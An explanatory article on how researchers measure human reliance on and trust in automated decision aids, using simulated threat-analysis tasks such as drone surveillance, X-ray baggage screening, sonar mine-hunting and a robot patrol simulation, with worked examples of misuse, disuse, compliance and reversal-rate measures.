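# Measuring human reliance on autonomous decision aids with simulated threat-analysis tasks

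## What is a simulated threat-analysis task, and what counts as relying on a decision aid?

A simulated threat-analysis task is a laboratory exercise in which a person judges whether something is dangerous, with advice from a machine. The person may examine a drone photograph, an X-ray of a suitcase or a sonar picture of the seabed. The machine is a decision aid, a system that offers a judgment or recommendation and leaves the final decision to the person. The aid is usually scripted, meaning that the experimenter wrote its answers in advance, including the errors, and so knows exactly how accurate it is. Researchers compare the person's decisions with the advice and with the truth to see when people rely on the aid (decide as it advises, or leave the task to it), when they override it (decide against its advice) and whether they were right to do so.

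Interest in how people rely on automation came from accidents and from underused equipment. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that supplied many of the field's definitions, describe both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Researchers can't rerun such events with better or worse advice, but in a simulation they can change the advice and keep everything else the same.

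### One trial from start to finish

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, ran a fairly typical version with 130 participants (average age 22.6). Each participant worked with a simulated swarm of drones at 100 sites, for ten seconds per site. Each trial began on a screen with a tracking task, in which the participant used a joystick to keep a drifting green circle near a crosshair. At the same moment, an automated threat detector signaled a threat with a red bar and a recorded voice saying "Danger", or no threat with a green bar and the word "Clear".

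The participant could accept the detector's verdict without checking it, or press a button to see four photographs of the site and search them for a human figure, which represented the threat. Each switch between the screens took half a second, and the participant could not see the circle while looking at the photographs. The participant pressed "Report" to declare a threat and did nothing to declare the site safe.

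The participant then received a score. A wrong decision about the threat earned no points, and a correct decision that the site was safe earned five. A correct report of a threat earned five points minus a deduction for time, so a report after four seconds earned three. Good tracking could add up to ten more points. The participant then saw whether the site was safe, whether the detector had been right and whether their own answer had been right, and rated their trust in the detector on a sliding scale.

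In this design, researchers measure reliance by what people do before they answer. Chung and Yang counted how often participants followed the alert without looking at the photographs and how often they checked the photographs first. Other experiments leave out the second task. In *TIP* (2023), a study of teams with several people and robots, a drone highlighted a possible threat in bright red and the participant had three seconds to click "Danger" or "Clear".

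In another variant, participants give their own judgment before receiving advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight greyscale aerial images, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol, for 650 milliseconds apiece. They then showed one image again without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. After that, a robot gave its opinion. The participant could repeat or reverse the first answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

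### Right and wrong advice, accepted or overridden

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can accept it or override it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse) | Appropriate override |

If the detector's output is "Clear" while a figure stands in one of the photographs, a participant who does nothing has over-relied on it. A participant who decides the site is safe after a correct "Danger" has under-relied. The same person can make both errors in one session. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which participants used a simulated face-recognition system to decide whether two faces belonged to one person. The participants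 did better with the system than without it, but they overturned some of its correct decisions and left some of its errors uncorrected. Participant and system together were less accurate than the system alone.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, introduced the terms "misuse" for over-reliance on automation that leads to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and "disuse" for the neglect or underuse of automation. Their third term, "abuse", refers to designers and managers automating a job without regard for the effects on the people who do it. Experimenters have since narrowed misuse and disuse to single decisions. For example, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice.

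The narrow definitions make the errors easy to count, but the count can be misleading. Suppose an aid is right at 90 of 100 sites, the person alone would be right at 70, and nothing distinguishes the sites where the aid fails. Following the aid every time is then a sensible policy, because the person will be right at 20 more sites than they would be alone, even though under the narrow definitions they will also have over-relied ten times.

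A match between a person's answer and the aid's advice is also weak evidence of reliance, because a person who had already spotted the figure before hearing "Danger" will answer "threat" with or without the aid. Collecting a first judgment, as Holbrook and colleagues did, helps because when a person changes an answer after the robot disagrees, the advice is the most likely cause.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and the base rate

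Researchers classify an aid's answers using four terms from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. A hit is a threat correctly reported, and a miss is a threat not reported. A false alarm is a report of a threat when there is none, and a correct rejection is a correct report that no threat is present. The terms also apply to the person's answers, so when the aid misses a threat and the person overrides it, the aid has a miss and the person has a hit. The base rate is the share of trials on which a threat is present.

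Chung and Yang gave different participants detectors of different reliability, meaning the share of the detector's judgments that were correct. The lowest and the highest of their five conditions looked like this over 100 trials:

| Outcome | Detector's report | Truth | Trials at 62% reliability | Trials at 70% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | "Danger" | Threat | 8 | 40 |
| Miss | "Clear" | Threat | 2 | 10 |
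| False alarm | "Danger" | No threat | 36 | 20 |
| Correct rejection | "Clear" | No threat | 54 | 30 |
| Base rate | | | 10% | 50% |

In both columns, the detector catches 80% of the threats and raises a false alarm at 40% of the safe sites. Its sensitivity (written d′), which is how well it tells threats from non-threats regardless of any tendency to answer "threat", is therefore the same. The second detector looks better only because the base rate has changed.

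The two conditions are very different for the participant, though. At the lower base rate, the detector shows "Danger" 44 times and is right 8 times (18%). At the higher one, it shows "Danger" 60 times and is right 40 times (67%), while the accuracy of "Clear" falls from 96% to 75%. Doubting every "Danger" is therefore reasonable in the first condition but less so in the second. At the lower base rate, a participant who never pressed "Report" would have missed every threat but still been right at 90 sites, compared with the detector's 62.

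A single reliability figure doesn't show all this, so researchers often count responses to the two kinds of advice separately. Compliance is acting on the aid's report of a threat. All-clear acceptance, as the term is used here, is accepting its report that there is none. Some papers, including Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), use "reliance" only for all-clear acceptance. Their results are easy to misread next to papers that use the word for both. Parasuraman and Riley had already traced much disuse to the base rate. They argued that people stop heeding alarms that go off falsely, and that alarms often do so because designers set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the danger is.

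### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. They connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

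How much people rely on an aid often differs from how much they trust it. An operator may trust an aid and mean to use it, then run out of time or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Under pressure, an operator may also rely on an aid without trusting it. If Chung and Yang had made the circle drift faster, for instance, participants might well have checked fewer photographs without trusting the detector any more. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), a review from the US Army Research Laboratory and a Navy research centre, cites real cases of people who reported high trust but still chose to work manually, and of people who reported low trust but still relied on a poor system when their workload was high.

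Self-confidence also affects whether people who trust an aid rely on it. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, set out the hypothesis that people compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is stronger. If that is right, trainees who become more skilled could start to override an aid they trust as much as before.

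In two threat-detection experiments, people's behaviour varied while their trust ratings stayed level. Chavaillaz and colleagues had certified airport screeners and students look for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of each group with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The screeners and students rated their trust in the aid about equally, but the screeners followed it more, both when it reported a target and when it reported none. With only 15 aided people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in trust, so the result is only suggestive.

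Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had a larger sample of 70 novices from a university, who searched sonar images for mines. Every participant worked with two versions of an aid. Both were right on 83 trials in 100, but one made 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the other made 12 false alarms and 5 misses. Participants who had not been told about the change were more willing to answer "mine" when the aid raised more alarms, even though half the images contained mines with both versions. The shift was small (from 1.12 to 1.01 on the measure of response bias) but statistically reliable. Trust ratings did not differ between the two versions, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the shift.

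Trust may still affect reliance. Chung and Yang identified 25 participants whose trust stayed very low throughout the experiment. They followed the detector without checking on 18% of trials, compared with 42% in the largest group. But the low-trust participants also ended the experiment more confident in their own performance (5.1 versus 4.1 on a seven-point scale), so it is hard to say how much of the difference in reliance was due to trust.

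The way researchers measure trust also blurs the distinction between trust and reliance. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a policy brief on military AI, reports that some researchers measure trust with surveys, others with physiological signals such as brain activity, and others by observing whether people take a system's advice. By Lee and See's definitions, the last method measures reliance rather than trust.

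An operator's trust in a system should match what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration, a term they take from work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See add a second requirement, resolution, which means that trust should change appreciably when capability does. A person who feels much the same about a detector that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Researchers now speak of calibrated reliance as well as calibrated trust, but trust and reliance are only loosely related, so evidence that one is calibrated is not automatically evidence that the other is.

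### Why researchers use threats

Experimenters can study advice-taking with almost any judgment, but threat analysis has features that make reliance easier to provoke and more interesting to measure. One is that the evidence is uncertain. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain the standard model, in which harmless and dangerous bags produce overlapping ranges of impressions in the observer, who has to pick a point beyond which to answer "threat". Because of the overlap, no cut-off avoids every error, so advice is useful and the observer has room to disagree with it. Holbrook and colleagues added to the uncertainty by never telling participants whether they or the robot had been right, because people who make grave decisions often do not find out in time.

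Threats can also be rare. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners detect a smaller share of dangerous items when such items seldom appear, because they become less inclined to answer "threat". Many airports therefore insert pre-recorded images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage, which raises the number of targets and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. In a simulation, experimenters set the base rate of threats themselves and often choose 50%, as both Chavaillaz and Knocton did. That yields plenty of data on threats but is unrealistic for an airport, where almost every bag is harmless.

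Finally, the two errors have different consequences. In mine-hunting, a false alarm takes up an operator's time, whereas a missed mine can sink a ship. Knocton and colleagues note that designers therefore tend to set mine-detection systems to report anything doubtful and accept the false alarms. For a drone crew, a false alarm may be the worse error because it can kill a civilian. Such stakes affect people's decisions, so a person who searches a bag after a "No target" message may have little doubt about the aid but not want to risk missing a target. An experiment that scores both errors equally, as Chung and Yang's did, removes that motive.

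There are several types of simulated threat-analysis task. In target identification, the person decides whether a figure, vehicle or place is hostile, as in the drone-warfare exercise of Holbrook and colleagues. In surveillance-image tasks, the person judges whether a threat appears in drone or satellite images. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, for example, a simulated system labelled satellite data as showing troops or no troops, with 67% or 84% accuracy, and participants could call up the data behind a label. Baggage tasks use X-ray images with guns, knives or explosives among ordinary belongings. Sonar tasks use images of the seabed in which a mine looks much like any other object of its size. In convoy tasks, the person chooses a route for a group of vehicles while an aid warns of likely attacks along the way. In urban patrol tasks,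 a robot scouts buildings and reports whether each is safe, and the person decides what precautions to take before going in.

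## How does the robot patrol simulation work, and what has it shown?

*Trust In Autonomous Systems For Threat Analysis* (Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues, 2018) describes a patrol simulation in which the participant looks over a street, reads a robot's assessment of the danger there and rates how far they trust it. Most other simulated threat-analysis tasks end in a decision, such as pressing "Report", firing a missile or letting a bag through. Experiments like the patrol simulation have shown a good deal about what raises and lowers trust in a robot that judges danger. The main patrol experiment shows much less about reliance, because participants never had to act and the experimenters never set which streets were dangerous.

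### The town and the robot

The research team, with funding from US Air Force and Army laboratories, wanted to know whether findings about trust in ordinary automation would apply to robots that interpret what they sense. An explosives detector gives a reading, and an operator can learn how often the reading is wrong. A robot that infers hostile intent from a face or a racing pulse is harder to check, because harmless people show the same signs. Matthews and colleagues give the example of airport security, where a frightened terrorist and a passenger afraid of flying may behave alike.

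They expected such robots to strain trust. An operator may not know whether a fault lies in a sensor or in the software that interprets it. If the robot can take on tasks of its own, the operator has to coordinate with it much as they would with a colleague. They may also start to doubt their own competence when it steps in to help. In a simulation, the team could introduce these strains one at a time, for instance by staging a sensor failure or a suspected cyber attack.

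The team built its town in Unreal Engine 4, a free program for making video games. The participant plays a soldier who patrols a small city with a robot partner, checking that the route is safe for a police SWAT team to follow. The streets have three levels of visible danger:

| | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buildings** | New | Slightly run-down and dirty, but intact | In disrepair, with broken or boarded windows |
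| **Suspicious objects** | One | Two, such as a discarded duffel bag | More, including smoke, fire or old containers |
| **People** | One in three seems angry | One or two make angry or violent gestures | People seem ready to fight or riot |

The designers gave the townspeople an even spread of skin tones and ages so that participants' social prejudices would have less influence on which streets looked dangerous.

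The team also varied the kind of evidence behind the robot's verdict. In one version, the robot relies on physical cues, such as heat readings that point to a fire. In the other, it draws psychological conclusions, such as inferring from a thermal camera that someone in the street is under suspicious stress. The robot is scripted and does no real analysis.

After each scene, participants rate how threatening it was, how psychological the robot's assessment was, and how confident they are in the robot's judgment and in its recommended action. Matthews and colleagues asked about judgment and action separately because people may accept a machine's judgment of a situation without wanting it to decide what to do.

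### Tools, teammates and the Robot Threat Assessment scale

The contrast between physical and psychological analysis is part of a theory about mental models, the simplified pictures people have of how a machine works. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) set out the latest version in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* People who see a robot as an advanced tool trust it according to how well it does its job. They may also expect it to work almost perfectly, and if they do, even occasional failures will damage their trust. People who see the robot as a humanlike teammate also want it to be competent, but they credit it with intentions too, and their trust depends partly on whether it seems honest and well-meaning.

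Whether people see the robot as a teammate or a tool depends on both the robot and the person. A humanlike voice or appearance encourages people to see it as a teammate, while a display of numbers encourages them to see it as a tool. Some people are also more inclined than others to treat machines as human.

In 2019 Matthews, Lin, Panganiban and Long published the Robot Threat Assessment scale (RoTA), a questionnaire meant to capture these differences in security work. It consists of 20 short written scenarios in which a person and a robot investigate a possible threat. In ten, the robot makes a physical analysis, such as detecting traces of explosives or using body heat to find people inside a building. In the other ten, it makes a psychological analysis, such as detecting aggression in a face or anxiety in a voice. After each scenario, respondents use an eight-point scale to rate how far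 the robot is making a psychological judgment, how confident they are that it is correct and how likely they would be to act on its recommendation.

Respondents trusted the physical analyses more than the psychological ones. Their confidence ratings also fell into two related clusters, one for each type of analysis, which the researchers took as a sign of two mental models. People with high expectations of automation in general tended to trust both kinds of robot. People with negative attitudes towards robots trusted psychological judgments less, even after the researchers controlled for general expectations of automation.

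An expert review of the questionnaire, the HRI Scale Database's *Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA) Scale*, rated it 38% because it met 5 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale (one of the 13 did not apply). The reviewers objected that the researchers had used the same respondents to find the two clusters and to confirm them, and had no second sample in which to compare the scale with other measures. The 2019 paper also does not reproduce the scenarios word for word, so readers can't easily judge whether the physical and psychological ones differ in other ways, such as how far-fetched the technology sounds.

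The two clusters also overlap heavily. Among the students in the patrol experiment that followed, confidence in robots that make physical analyses correlated at 0.69 with confidence in robots that make psychological ones (a perfect correlation would be 1). Students who trusted one kind of robot therefore tended to trust the other.

### 118 students and 24 streets

The team's main experiment with the simulator appeared in 2022. The participants were 118 psychology students (62 men and 56 women, aged 18 to 40) at a large state university in the south-eastern United States, who received course credit. A convoy of dignitaries replaced the SWAT team in the scenario, and participants had to look for terrorist threats along its route. Half read messages based on physical analysis throughout, and the other half read messages based on psychological analysis. Both groups saw the same 24 streets and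 received the same verdicts.

Participants saw each street from the soldier's point of view for about 20 seconds. A text message from the robot then covered part of the screen, giving a reason and a verdict of "safe" or "threat". Participants never saw the robot. They could watch the scene again up to three times without the message. They then rated the likelihood of a threat, their emotions and the robot's assessment on five-point scales, and moved on to the next street without being told whether the robot had been right.

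The experimenters told participants that the scenarios covered technologies that already existed or were in development, and asked them to consider how plausible it was that each technology would work as intended. Participants' trust ratings were therefore partly judgments of a technology based on its description, rather than of a partner based on its past performance.

The robot's verdicts were not evenly spread across the streets:

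| Robot's verdict | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| **Threat** | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The experimenters wanted the robot to behave realistically, which to them meant usually calling calm streets safe and menacing ones threatening. They feared that showing every combination of street type and robot verdict equally often would quickly destroy participants' trust in the robot and make the results hard to generalise.

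That worry is sensible, but the solution leaves the experiment with the least data on cases where the robot's verdict contradicts how the scene looks. Only one calm street drew a "threat" verdict and only one menacing street drew a "safe" verdict, so anything peculiar to those two scenes affects the result. In 2018, Matthews and colleagues had singled out such disagreements as perhaps the most important cases for assessing trust, because they show whether a person will believe the robot over their own senses.

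### Trust depended on whether the robot agreed with the scene

Participants' trust ratings were highest, at around 4 out of 5, when the robot's verdict matched the look of the street, and fell to around 2.5 when the two conflicted. The interaction between verdict and danger level had a partial eta squared of 0.67, which is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. It means the interaction accounted for about two thirds of the variation in ratings left after setting aside the other effects. The statistical test gives good grounds for expecting the same result from other students who see these scenes, but not for assuming it would hold with other streets.

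Even in conflict, ratings stayed well above the bottom of the scale, so participants did not dismiss the robot outright. Across all 24 scenes, their average confidence in its assessment (3.51) was very slightly but reliably higher than their average willingness to act on its recommendations (3.44).

The type of analysis had no overall effect on trust. The experimenters had expected students to trust the physical robot more, as respondents had in the 2019 questionnaire. The simulation may not have shown this difference because questionnaire respondents rate both kinds of robot and can compare them, whereas each student saw only X-ray images or only psychological assessments. The students could also see a street, so they had something besides the technology to base their judgments on.

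The messages may also have been too weak to change how participants saw the robot. The group that received psychological messages rated the robot's judgments as only slightly more psychological than the physical group did (3.24 versus 2.81 on the five-point scale). The physical group's rating was already near the middle of the scale, which suggests that few of its members saw the robot as purely a tool.

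The exception was the calm street that the robot labelled a "threat". The scene showed office buildings and seven people near a bus stop. The physical message said that an X-ray camera had picked up a weapon and several unknown objects, while the psychological message reported agitated, disorganised speech, inaudible to the participant. Trust was fairly low in both groups but higher in the group that received the physical message. The students may have found a hidden weapon more believable than agitated speech they could not hear, or a weapon may be a better reason to call a street dangerous. The experimenters acknowledged that they could not separate these explanations with only one scene.

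### Existing attitudes mattered more when the robot judged people

Before the patrol, participants had filled in the RoTA and three other questionnaires about robots and automation. The experimenters then looked at how well the answers predicted each person's average trust during the task. The main correlations were:

| What the questionnaire measured | Physical analysis | Psychological analysis |
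|---|---|---|
| Intention to rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| RoTA: confidence in physical analyses | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| RoTA: confidence in psychological analyses | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Belief that automation either works perfectly or is useless | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| Dislike of interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |

Students who already viewed robots favourably trusted this one more in the psychological group, but such views made little difference in the physical group. Matthews and colleagues cite the result for the psychological half of the RoTA as validation of the scale. It fits their theory, under which people who believe that robots can read human intentions should trust a robot more when it claims to do so.

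Other results in the table fit the predictions less well. The researchers had expected the intention to rely on a robot, and confidence in physical analyses, to matter mainly in the physical group, since neither involves humanlike judgment, but both mattered mainly in the psychological group. As predicted, the belief that automation is all or nothing lowered trust mainly among participants who had a "tool" for a partner, but the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance.

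The students' uncertainty about how well the psychological robot worked could also explain most of these results, whether or not they saw it as a teammate. Most people have some idea of what an X-ray camera can do, so they can decide whether to believe a robot that uses one, whatever their general opinion of robots. They have much less idea whether software can detect hostility in a voice, so they may rely on what they already think about robots. The experiment did not test the two explanations against each other.

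The group differences are also less certain than they appear in the table. The experimenters compared the two groups on 15 predictors of trust during the task, and only the largest difference (for willingness to act on psychological analyses, a RoTA measure) would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. With 59 people in each group, they had a 65% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so they could easily have missed a weak link between attitudes and trust in the physical group. A regression analysis, which considers several predictors together, confirmed that two RoTA measures of attitudes to psychological judgment predicted trust differently in the two groups, but found no such difference for the intention to rely on robots.

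Anxiety does not seem to explain the link between attitudes to robots and trust. Some students with negative attitudes reported more anxiety during the patrol, and anxiety rose as the streets became more menacing. But the correlations between attitudes and trust hardly changed when the experimenters controlled for how anxious and threatened each person felt.

The experimenters suggested that an organisation could use these scales to choose operators with moderate scores, avoiding people who trust robots too much or too little. They also suggested tailoring the robot's messages to the operator, stressing its fallibility to enthusiasts and its competence to sceptics. These suggestions are premature, because we can't tell whether the enthusiasts trusted this robot too much without knowing how often it was wrong.

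### Why the experiment cannot measure over-reliance

In the patrol experiment, the experimenters decided how dangerous each street would look and which verdict the robot would give, but they never specified whether a threat was present. The robot's verdicts therefore could not be scored as hits, misses or false alarms. The experimenters acknowledged this and wrote that they could not define the best level of trust.

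The look of the street doesn't establish whether the robot's verdict was correct, because a robot with an X-ray camera can find what a person can't see. Matthews and colleagues came close to treating the two as the same in 2018, when they described the robot as quite reliable, so that its evaluations would generally match the scene. If someone among the seven people at the bus stop had a concealed weapon, the "threat" verdict was correct and the students who doubted it were wrong. If the camera had malfunctioned, their doubt was justified, but their ratings would be the same in either case. The robot could also have been right to call the menacing street safe, since people can shout and wave their arms outside a boarded-up shop without planning to attack a convoy.

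Participants also made no decision that could count as accepting or overriding the advice. The closest measure was their stated likelihood of acting on the robot's recommendations. In Lee and See's model, this is an intention, which is one step closer to behaviour than trust is. The measure added almost no information because it correlated at 0.94 with confidence in the robot's assessment. The instructions asked participants to rate the two independently, but the messages, as the experimenters describe them, contained a reason and a verdict without separately proposing an action, so participants may have had little basis for telling the two apart.

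A correlation that high probably means that people answer two similar questions on the same screen in similar ways. It could instead mean that people who trust a robot will nearly always act on its advice, but when researchers observe behaviour directly, people's trust in a robot quite often doesn't match whether they follow its advice.

The trust ratings also overlap only moderately with a standard questionnaire. After the patrol, participants completed 14 items from an established scale of trust in robots, and their scores correlated at 0.50 with their average ratings during the task. The two measures therefore share about a quarter of their variation.

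Participants' ratings of the likelihood of a threat may be better evidence of the robot's influence, because participants gave them after reading its message. The average rating rose from 1.55 in low-danger streets to 2.61 in medium-danger ones and 3.54 in high-danger ones. The experimenters took this as proof that the scenery had worked. But the robot also reported a threat in one of the eight low-danger streets, four of the medium ones and seven of the high ones, so its reports may have caused some of the rise.

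The medium streets would best show whether the robot influenced participants' danger ratings, because it labeled four of them "threat" and four "safe". If participants rated the "threat" streets as more dangerous, the robot had probably influenced them, although differences between the streets could also play a part. The published results give only the average rating for each danger level. Having participants rate each street before and after the robot's message would give a much clearer answer.

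Another limit is that participants received no feedback, so some may have believed through all 24 streets that the robot was nearly always right, and others that it was guessing. The experiment therefore records participants' first impressions of the robot's competence.

### Were the students reasoning like Bayesians?

The experimenters concluded that participants were broadly rational, and compared them to Bayesian decision-makers. Bayes' rule says how to combine what one already believes with new evidence. Here, the prior belief is how likely a threat seems from the look of the street, and the new evidence is the robot's verdict. The weight of that verdict depends on the robot's hit rate in dangerous streets and its false-alarm rate in safe ones:

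P(threat | "threat") = (prior × hit rate) / (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the robot has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The chance that its verdict is correct would then be:

| Chance of a threat, judging by the street | "Threat" is correct | "Safe" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 31% |

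The students' ratings followed the same general pattern, with high confidence when the robot's verdict fitted the street and low confidence when it didn't. They could have considered the robot a fairly good detector on every street and still doubted a "threat" verdict at a quiet bus stop, for the same reason that a "Danger" alert is less likely to be right when threats are rare. If so, the rating that the experimenters call trust would be closer to confidence in a single verdict than to trust as Lee and See define it.

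But a much cruder habit would produce the same pattern. A person could trust their own judgment and rate the robot lower whenever it disagreed. To distinguish this habit from Bayesian reasoning, an experimenter would have to vary the robot's accuracy and tell participants what it was. If the hit rate were 99% and the false-alarm rate 1%, a "threat" verdict in the 10% street would be correct about 92% of the time, and a Bayesian would mostly believe it. Someone who only checked for agreement would still doubt it. The students knew neither the robot's accuracy nor the base rate of threats, so the experiment can't show which they were doing.

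The Bayesian reading also assumes that the students' first impressions were informative. Broken windows may indicate a rough neighbourhood, but they are weak evidence of whether someone has planted a bomb there. The experimenters noted that such cues are an imperfect guide and that real threat analysis requires attention to more specific signs. A participant who lets a tidy street outweigh an X-ray image of a weapon may be applying Bayes' rule correctly to a bad estimate. The result is therefore compatible with good reasoning but does not show that the participants reasoned well.

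### A robot that usually disagreed

In a more recent study from the same group, Matthews and colleagues again had participants judge urban scenes in an immersive simulation with a robot partner, though they don't say whether it ran on the same software. They designed the scenes so that the robot would disagree with the participant in most of them, a situation the patrol experiment mostly avoided. They then varied how the robot communicated to see what would make people willing to compromise in their final threat evaluation.

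Some participants could question the robot in a scripted dialogue and hear why it disagreed with them. Others also heard "inner speech", a running account of how the robot reached its conclusion. The comparison groups received either a single message explaining the conclusion or a statement that the robot had good intentions. The researchers expected dialogue and inner speech to increase both trust and willingness to compromise, but found the opposite.

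Cumings's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Expanding on the Impact of Humanness on One's Willingness to Trust*, probably reports the same experiment, since Cumings also co-wrote the 2026 article and the designs closely match. In the dissertation, trust also fell when the robot provided inner speech.

The researchers explain this using the two mental models. People may see a robot that talks through its reasoning as a teammate, and a teammate who keeps disagreeing can seem obstructive. They still see a robot that delivers a short message as a tool, and they can put up with a tool that sometimes errs in a difficult setting. This would also help explain why inner speech has improved people's impressions of robots in experiments where a physical robot cooperated with them.

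The idea is reasonable, but the researchers proposed it after the results had contradicted their prediction. There are simpler explanations. A longer justification gives a sceptical listener more to find fault with, and participants who had to listen to a robot they already thought was mistaken may just have become impatient. Lower trust and less compromise are also not necessarily worse outcomes, because if the robot was wrong about most of the streets, the participants who refused to compromise were right.

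### A related task with known odds

The group has also developed a simpler task with features that the patrol simulation lacks. Participants see a picture of one human figure and judge whether that person is a security threat. Some cues are visible in the picture, and others come in a message from a partner, either an AI called SentinelAI or a human called Morgan. The partner has access to sensors that can detect things such as physiological signs of aggression. The experimenters fixed the probability of a threat for every combination of cues and trained participants beforehand to tell strong cues from weak ones.

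They analyse the answers with the Brunswik Lens Model, which describes judgment as a weighted sum of cues:

judged threat = w₁ × cue₁ + w₂ × cue₂ + … + error

A second equation of the same form describes how the cues relate to the actual threat. The researchers estimate the weights in the first equation from a participant's answers and compare them with the true weights in the second. In an invented example, if the true weight for sensor evidence of aggression is 0.6 and a participant gives it 0.3, the difference measures how much the participant underuses the partner's information. The patrol experiment had no second equation, so the researchers had nothing to compare the students' judgments with.

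Participants in the new task weighted most cues fairly sensibly. Their clearest lapses involved a few cues, including aggression, which they weighted less when the partner reported it than when they could see it themselves. This is a mild form of under-reliance, and Matthews and colleagues could identify it as an error only because they had set the true weights.

Cumings compared human and AI partners in a task of this kind to test whether people discount information because it comes from a machine, which might have explained the poor results of inner speech. Participants with an AI partner made less use of all the information, including what they could see for themselves, so they were not discounting the AI's cues in particular. The effect was modest (partial eta squared = 0.075), and Cumings concluded that it could not account for the loss of trust in the patrol scenes.

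## How is a choice to accept or override turned into a measure?

In most threat-analysis experiments, unlike in the patrol simulation, researchers know the correct answer on every trial, so they can count how often a person accepts right and wrong advice. Nearly every measure of reliance is a ratio of such counts, and the same person can look careful on one ratio and gullible on another. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately and found no agreed set of measures.

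An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. An operator examines X-ray images of 200 bags, 40 of which contain a weapon. For each bag, an aid reports "Threat" or "Clear". It detects 36 of the weapons and raises 16 false alarms, so it is right about 90% of the bags.

| Aid's report | Truth | Bags | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Threat" | Weapon | 36 | 30 | 6 |
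| "Threat" | No weapon | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| "Clear" | No weapon | 144 | 140 | 4 |
| "Clear" | Weapon | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 200 | 183 | 17 |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Advice accepted / all advice = 183/200 | 91.5% |
| Misuse | Wrong advice accepted / wrong advice seen = 13/20 | 65% |
| Disuse | 1 − (right advice accepted / right advice seen) = 1 − 170/180 | 5.6% |
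| Compliance | "Threat" reports accepted / all "Threat" reports = 40/52 | 76.9% |
| All-clear acceptance | "Clear" reports accepted / all "Clear" reports = 143/148 | 96.6% |
| Final accuracy | Correct final decisions / all decisions = 177/200 | 88.5% |

### Agreement and reversal

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect, because the experimenter does not need to know the truth. But it includes the answers the operator would have given anyway. Suppose the operator alone is right about 77% of bags, whether or not they contain a weapon, and makes errors independently of the aid. If the experimenter hid the advice, the operator's answers would still match it on about 72% of bags (0.77 × 0.90 where both are right, plus 0.23 × 0.10 where both are wrong). Most of the 91.5% agreement is therefore not evidence of reliance. Raees and Papangelis excluded from their review any study that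 measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind.

When participants give a first judgment before seeing the advice, as in Holbrook and colleagues' drone task, researchers can calculate a reversal rate:

reversal rate = first judgments changed to match the aid / first judgments that differed from the aid

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability that they follow the aid's recommendation. It leaves reliance undefined when the person and the aid agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person is following the aid or their own judgment.

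Suppose the operator had judged the bags first and disagreed with the aid on 56 of them, as the 72% implies. In a yes/no task, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so there are four possible outcomes. The names in the table come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

| First judgment | Advice | Operator keeps the first judgment | Operator changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 7 (correct self-reliance) | 8 (over-reliance) |
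| Wrong | Right | 10 (incorrect self-reliance) | 31 (correct AI reliance) |

The reversal rate is 39/56, or 70%. Following the advice corrected 31 answers and made 8 correct ones wrong, which raised the operator's correct decisions from 154 to 177. The operator misused the advice 13 times by accepting it when it was wrong, but in 5 of those cases it only confirmed a mistake the operator had already made in the first judgment.

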